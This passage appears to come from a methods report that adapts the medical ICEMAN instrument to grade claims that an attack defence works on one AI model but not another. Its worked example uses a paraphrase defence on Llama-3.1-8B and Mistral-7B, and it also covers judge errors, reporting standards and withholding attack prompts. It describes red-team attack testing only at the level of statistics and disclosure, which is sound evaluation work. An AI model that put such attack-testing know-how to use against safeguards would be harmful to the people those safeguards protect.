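The tool's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), first has users specify the claim by naming one outcome, one patient characteristic and one scale. The scale matters because an effect can be similar across groups on one scale but differ on another. For example, a diabetes prevention programme cut the risk by a similar proportion in every group of patients but had a much larger absolute effect in those at high risk.

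Investigators must also measure the characteristic before treatment can change it. In one trial, intensive insulin treatment seemed to harm patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and help those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were no longer comparable. If a fix changes how often a model refuses, an AI evaluator would make the same mistake by testing the fix only on conversations in which the model did not refuse at first.

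Users then answer five questions about the trial. Each has four possible answers.

| Question | Definitely lowers credibility | Probably lowers it, or unclear | Probably raises it | Definitely raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | No, or they predicted the opposite | Vague prediction, or no direction | Yes, but no earlier protocol shows it | Yes, in an earlier protocol |
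| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | It points the other way | Little or none | Some, but limited or indirect | Strong and directly relevant |
| What is the p value of the interaction test? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01 and up to 0.05, or no test | Above 0.005 and up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| Did they test few characteristics, or allow for the number? | Many (such as more than 10), no correction | 4 to 10 or unstated, no correction | 3 or fewer, but no earlier protocol | 3 or fewer with a protocol, or corrected |
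| If the characteristic is a number, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Chosen to fit the data | Unexplained | Fixed in advance | No cut-off used |

A prediction has to include a direction, because "the effect may differ by sex" fits almost any result. An early trial of aspirin in patients who had had a mini-stroke found that it prevented strokes in men but not in women. The investigators had not predicted this, and later studies failed to confirm it, but many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years.

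Under the manual, the direction of an earlier result matters more than its size. Small trials will give different estimates of the same real difference, and some will point the wrong way by chance.

The third question uses the p value that the investigators reported, whether or not they corrected it for the number of tests. The PLATO trial's regional difference gets the second-lowest answer on this question. The fourth question covers the number of tests. The manual's example is a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries, whose investigators tested more than 20 characteristics without correction. The surgery seemed to help less in patients on low-dose aspirin, but a later trial that assigned aspirin doses at random suggested the opposite.

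The last question rarely applies to a comparison between two named models, but it would apply to a claim that models above a certain size share a weakness. An evaluator who tries several size cutoffs and reports the one with the biggest gap has made several comparisons. The manual also has an optional question about other evidence, such as whether the effect changes steadily with the characteristic or appears in related outcomes.

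The answers lead to one of four grades:

| Grade | Approximate chance that the difference is real | What the manual advises |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 25% | Use the overall result for every subgroup |
| Low | 25% to 50% | Use the overall result, but mention the uncertainty |
| Moderate | 51% to 75% | Use separate results, but mention the uncertainty |
| High | Above 75% | Use separate results |

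The manual gives some guidance on choosing the grade, but no formula. If every answer definitely or probably lowers credibility, the grade is very low. Two "definitely lowers" answers usually limit the grade to low, however good the others are. One "definitely lowers" answer, or two "probably lowers" answers, usually limits it to moderate. A claim with neither kind of answer will very likely get a high grade.

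A very small p value doesn't make up for weaknesses in the other evidence. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, injured patients treated within an hour had a 32% lower risk of bleeding to death, while those treated after three hours had a 44% higher risk. The interaction had a p value below 0.0001, and the investigators said they had predicted its direction. The manual still grades the claim as only moderate, and notes that no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

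*Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team made the tool. They found 36 possible criteria in 150 publications, along with 30 earlier checklists, none of which had been tested with users before publication. A group of 15 experts rated the criteria and drafted the questions. Then 17 researchers and journal editors tried drafts on published claims, and the team revised the tool based on their comments.

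The experts disagreed about the p value thresholds, which the paper describes as arbitrary. When the tool came out, nobody had tested whether two people would give the same claim the same grade. It is also hard to tell whether claims with high grades hold up more often, because so few claims are retested. The percentages are therefore based on the experts' rough judgement rather than measurement.

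### What AI evaluators have so far

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates:

- Define what the rate is supposed to measure.
- Compare only quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- Check that answering the "harmful" prompts would really count as a failure.
- Report the judge's errors separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method.

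The last recommendation matters more for AI than for many drug trials, where the main outcome is often death, which takes little judgement to assess. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Many published studies don't make clear how they calculated the success rate.

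The US government has drafted broader guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing, running and reporting automated tests, mainly for the technical staff who run them. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. (AI 800-3, its report on statistical models, is a separate publication.) In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about another kind of study, which measures how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

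The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers statistical uncertainty, test settings and how to qualify claims. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should also recommend repeated runs of each task, because a developer can more easily target a fix when a model always fails the same tasks than when it fails different ones each time.

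In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed guidance that builds on the NIST draft. The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), tells evaluators to score all models by the same criteria and to check automated judges against human ones. If they adjust a test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But the guidance doesn't cover attack testing or the interpretation of results, so it offers little direct help with a model-specific claim.

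Two medical requirements are still missing from this guidance. Neither Chouldechova and colleagues nor the NIST practices that Princeton discusses call for evaluators to state in advance which model they expect to be weaker. Under the international guidance, evaluators should define beforehand what they are measuring, but that is different from predicting the result. PREP-Eval, a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, has been proposed, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites it as a manuscript under review.

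Evaluators should also be required to list every comparison they made. Some, such as Kotawala, already do so voluntarily. A record of changes to the test is useful, but it doesn't show how many models and attacks an evaluator examined before choosing one to write about. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to publish their results item by item. Readers could then count the comparisons an evaluator could have made, which is a good substitute when nobody kept a list.

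### A reporting standard, filled in for one claim

The nine items below combine the medical rules, the AI recommendations and the statistical methods for comparing models. No journal or agency has adopted them as a standard. The last column applies them to the claim that the paraphrase defence works on Llama-3.1-8B but not on Mistral-7B.

| Item | What to report | The paraphrase claim |
|---|---|---|
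| Claim | The difference between models, stated as an interaction, with its scale | Paraphrasing lowers the log-odds of a successful attack more on Llama than on Mistral |
| Family of comparisons | Every test that could have produced the finding | At least four, one for each defence; p = 0.015 before correction and 0.06 after |
| Prediction | Whether the evaluator predicted the direction, and where the dated record is | Unclear |
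| Raw counts | Failures and attempts for every model and kind of input, with and without the fix | Mistral 10 → 12 of 20, Llama 9 → 1 of 20, for two kinds of prompt combined |
| Judge's errors | False-positive and true-positive rates for each model | Not measured; the judge is known to have counted many of Llama's refusals as successes |
| Interaction | The estimate and its 95% confidence interval | 3.15 in log-odds (0.62 to 5.68) |
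| Shrunken estimate | The estimate after shrinkage, and the assumed or estimated variation between models | 1.7 if fixes' effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 1, or 0.7 if it is 0.5 |
| Repetition | Results on new prompts, with another judge or from another team | None known |
| Versions and dates | The exact model versions, settings and test dates | Needs more than the names, since Mistral-7B has had several releases |

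Two models are far too few to show how much a fix's effect varies between models, so the shrunken estimate requires an assumption about that variation. If the standard deviation of the effect across models is 1 in log-odds, the variance of the difference between two models is 2. The sampling variance is 1.66, so w is 2 ÷ 3.66, or 0.55, and the estimate falls from 3.15 to 1.7. The odds ratio on Mistral is then about six times that on Llama, compared with 23 times under the raw estimate. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only about twice as large. Even with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the shrunken estimate runs from −0.15 to 3.6, which includes zero.

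The claim gets these answers from ICEMAN, with the AI model in place of the patient's characteristic:

| Question | Answer | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | Unclear | Probably lowers |
| Earlier evidence | Little or none known for this defence on these models | Probably lowers |
| Interaction test | p = 0.015 | Probably lowers |
| Number of tests | Four defences, no correction | Probably lowers |
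| Cut-offs | Does not apply | None |

The fourth answer takes some interpretation. It is based on the number of characteristics, and the model is the only one here. But according to the ICEMAN manual, users should also consider other sources of multiple testing, which here means the four defences.

All four answers lower credibility, so the grade is very low. If Niloy and Rahaman had written down the correct prediction beforehand, the first answer would improve, but the other three would still be weak. The grade would then probably rise only to low, or to moderate at best.

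In the manual, a very low grade means there is very likely no difference. That seems too strong for AI models, because Zhang and colleagues have much better evidence of a defence that helps one model and harms another. It is more reasonable to say that this experiment gives little reason to treat Llama and Mistral differently. Following the manual, a developer would use the overall result for both models, a fall from 19 successful attacks in 40 to 13 in 40. Chance could easily explain that fall too (p = 0.17), so the developer doesn't yet have good evidence that paraphrasing is worth using on both models.

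A new experiment could raise the grade a lot if the evaluator recorded the prediction that paraphrasing helps Llama more, named a single test and used new prompts. If paraphrasing really leaves Mistral's rate at 50% and cuts Llama's from 50% to 25%, about 200 independent prompts would give an 80% chance of a p value of 0.005 or less. Each model would answer every prompt with and without the defence, giving 800 final responses. With that result, and Niloy and Rahaman's as earlier evidence, no answer to ICEMAN's core questions would lower the claim's credibility, and the claim could get a high grade. The evaluator would still have to check the judge on both models, because ICEMAN has no core question about errors in measuring the outcome.

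### The cost of full reporting

Most of the nine items take little time if the evaluator plans for them. Writing a prediction takes a few minutes, and a script can produce the counts and intervals. Repeating the test and measuring the judge's errors take the most work. The corrected difference in the earlier example had a margin of error of 18 percentage points with 50 real failures and 50 other responses labelled for each of two models. Halving that margin requires four times as many labels, or 800 in all. At two minutes each, that is about 27 hours of work, and more if the models fail so rarely that real failures are hard to find.

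These costs are hardest for small teams to meet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that outside evaluators are often short of resources, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A team that can't afford the labels can still publish a claim as exploratory and state that the judge's errors are unknown, so readers know what to check before anyone builds a fix.

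Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with a comparison are often impossible to correct afterwards unless someone logged the data in fine detail. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Niloy and Rahaman also saved too little data. Their content judge could see only the 500 characters they had stored from each response.

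Someone who only wants to show that an attack works doesn't need to meet the full standard. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from their criticism because it produces useful examples of failures and isn't meant to measure a rate.

### Publishing the data but not the attacks

The best evidence for a model-specific claim is the full set of prompts and responses, but publishing it could give people working attacks. The responses may also be dangerous if they contain real help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Telling the developer first and publishing after a fix reduces the risk for a hosted model. It does much less for a model with downloadable weights, because people can keep using old copies.

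Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by publishing a table of results without the text of the prompts. Each row would give a code for the prompt, a code for its group of similar prompts, the kind of attack, the model version, the date, whether the fix was on, and each judge's verdict. Readers could then compare models prompt by prompt, account for near-duplicates and run their own permutation tests. For the paraphrase result, the table would have shown which of the 20 prompts changed on each model, information that is now missing. An attacker would learn which model is weak to which kind of attack, but not how to carry one out.

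Readers can't check the judge from codes and verdicts, though. The mistake with curly apostrophes was found in the text of responses that the judge had counted as successful attacks but were actually refusals. These were mostly safe to publish, but an evaluator who withheld every "success" would have hidden the evidence of the error. Someone outside the team therefore needs access to the withheld text, under an agreement not to share it, and should label a sample from each model. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so that the reviewer can confirm their copy matches.

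Keeping the prompts private also prevents developers from training their models on them, deliberately or by accident, so a later test on the same prompts remains fair. But it makes independent replication harder. A team that can't see the original prompts has to write its own from a description of the kind of attack. If it fails to find the weakness, it can't tell whether the first result was wrong or its own prompts were different. Sharing the originals privately with that team would let it run both sets.
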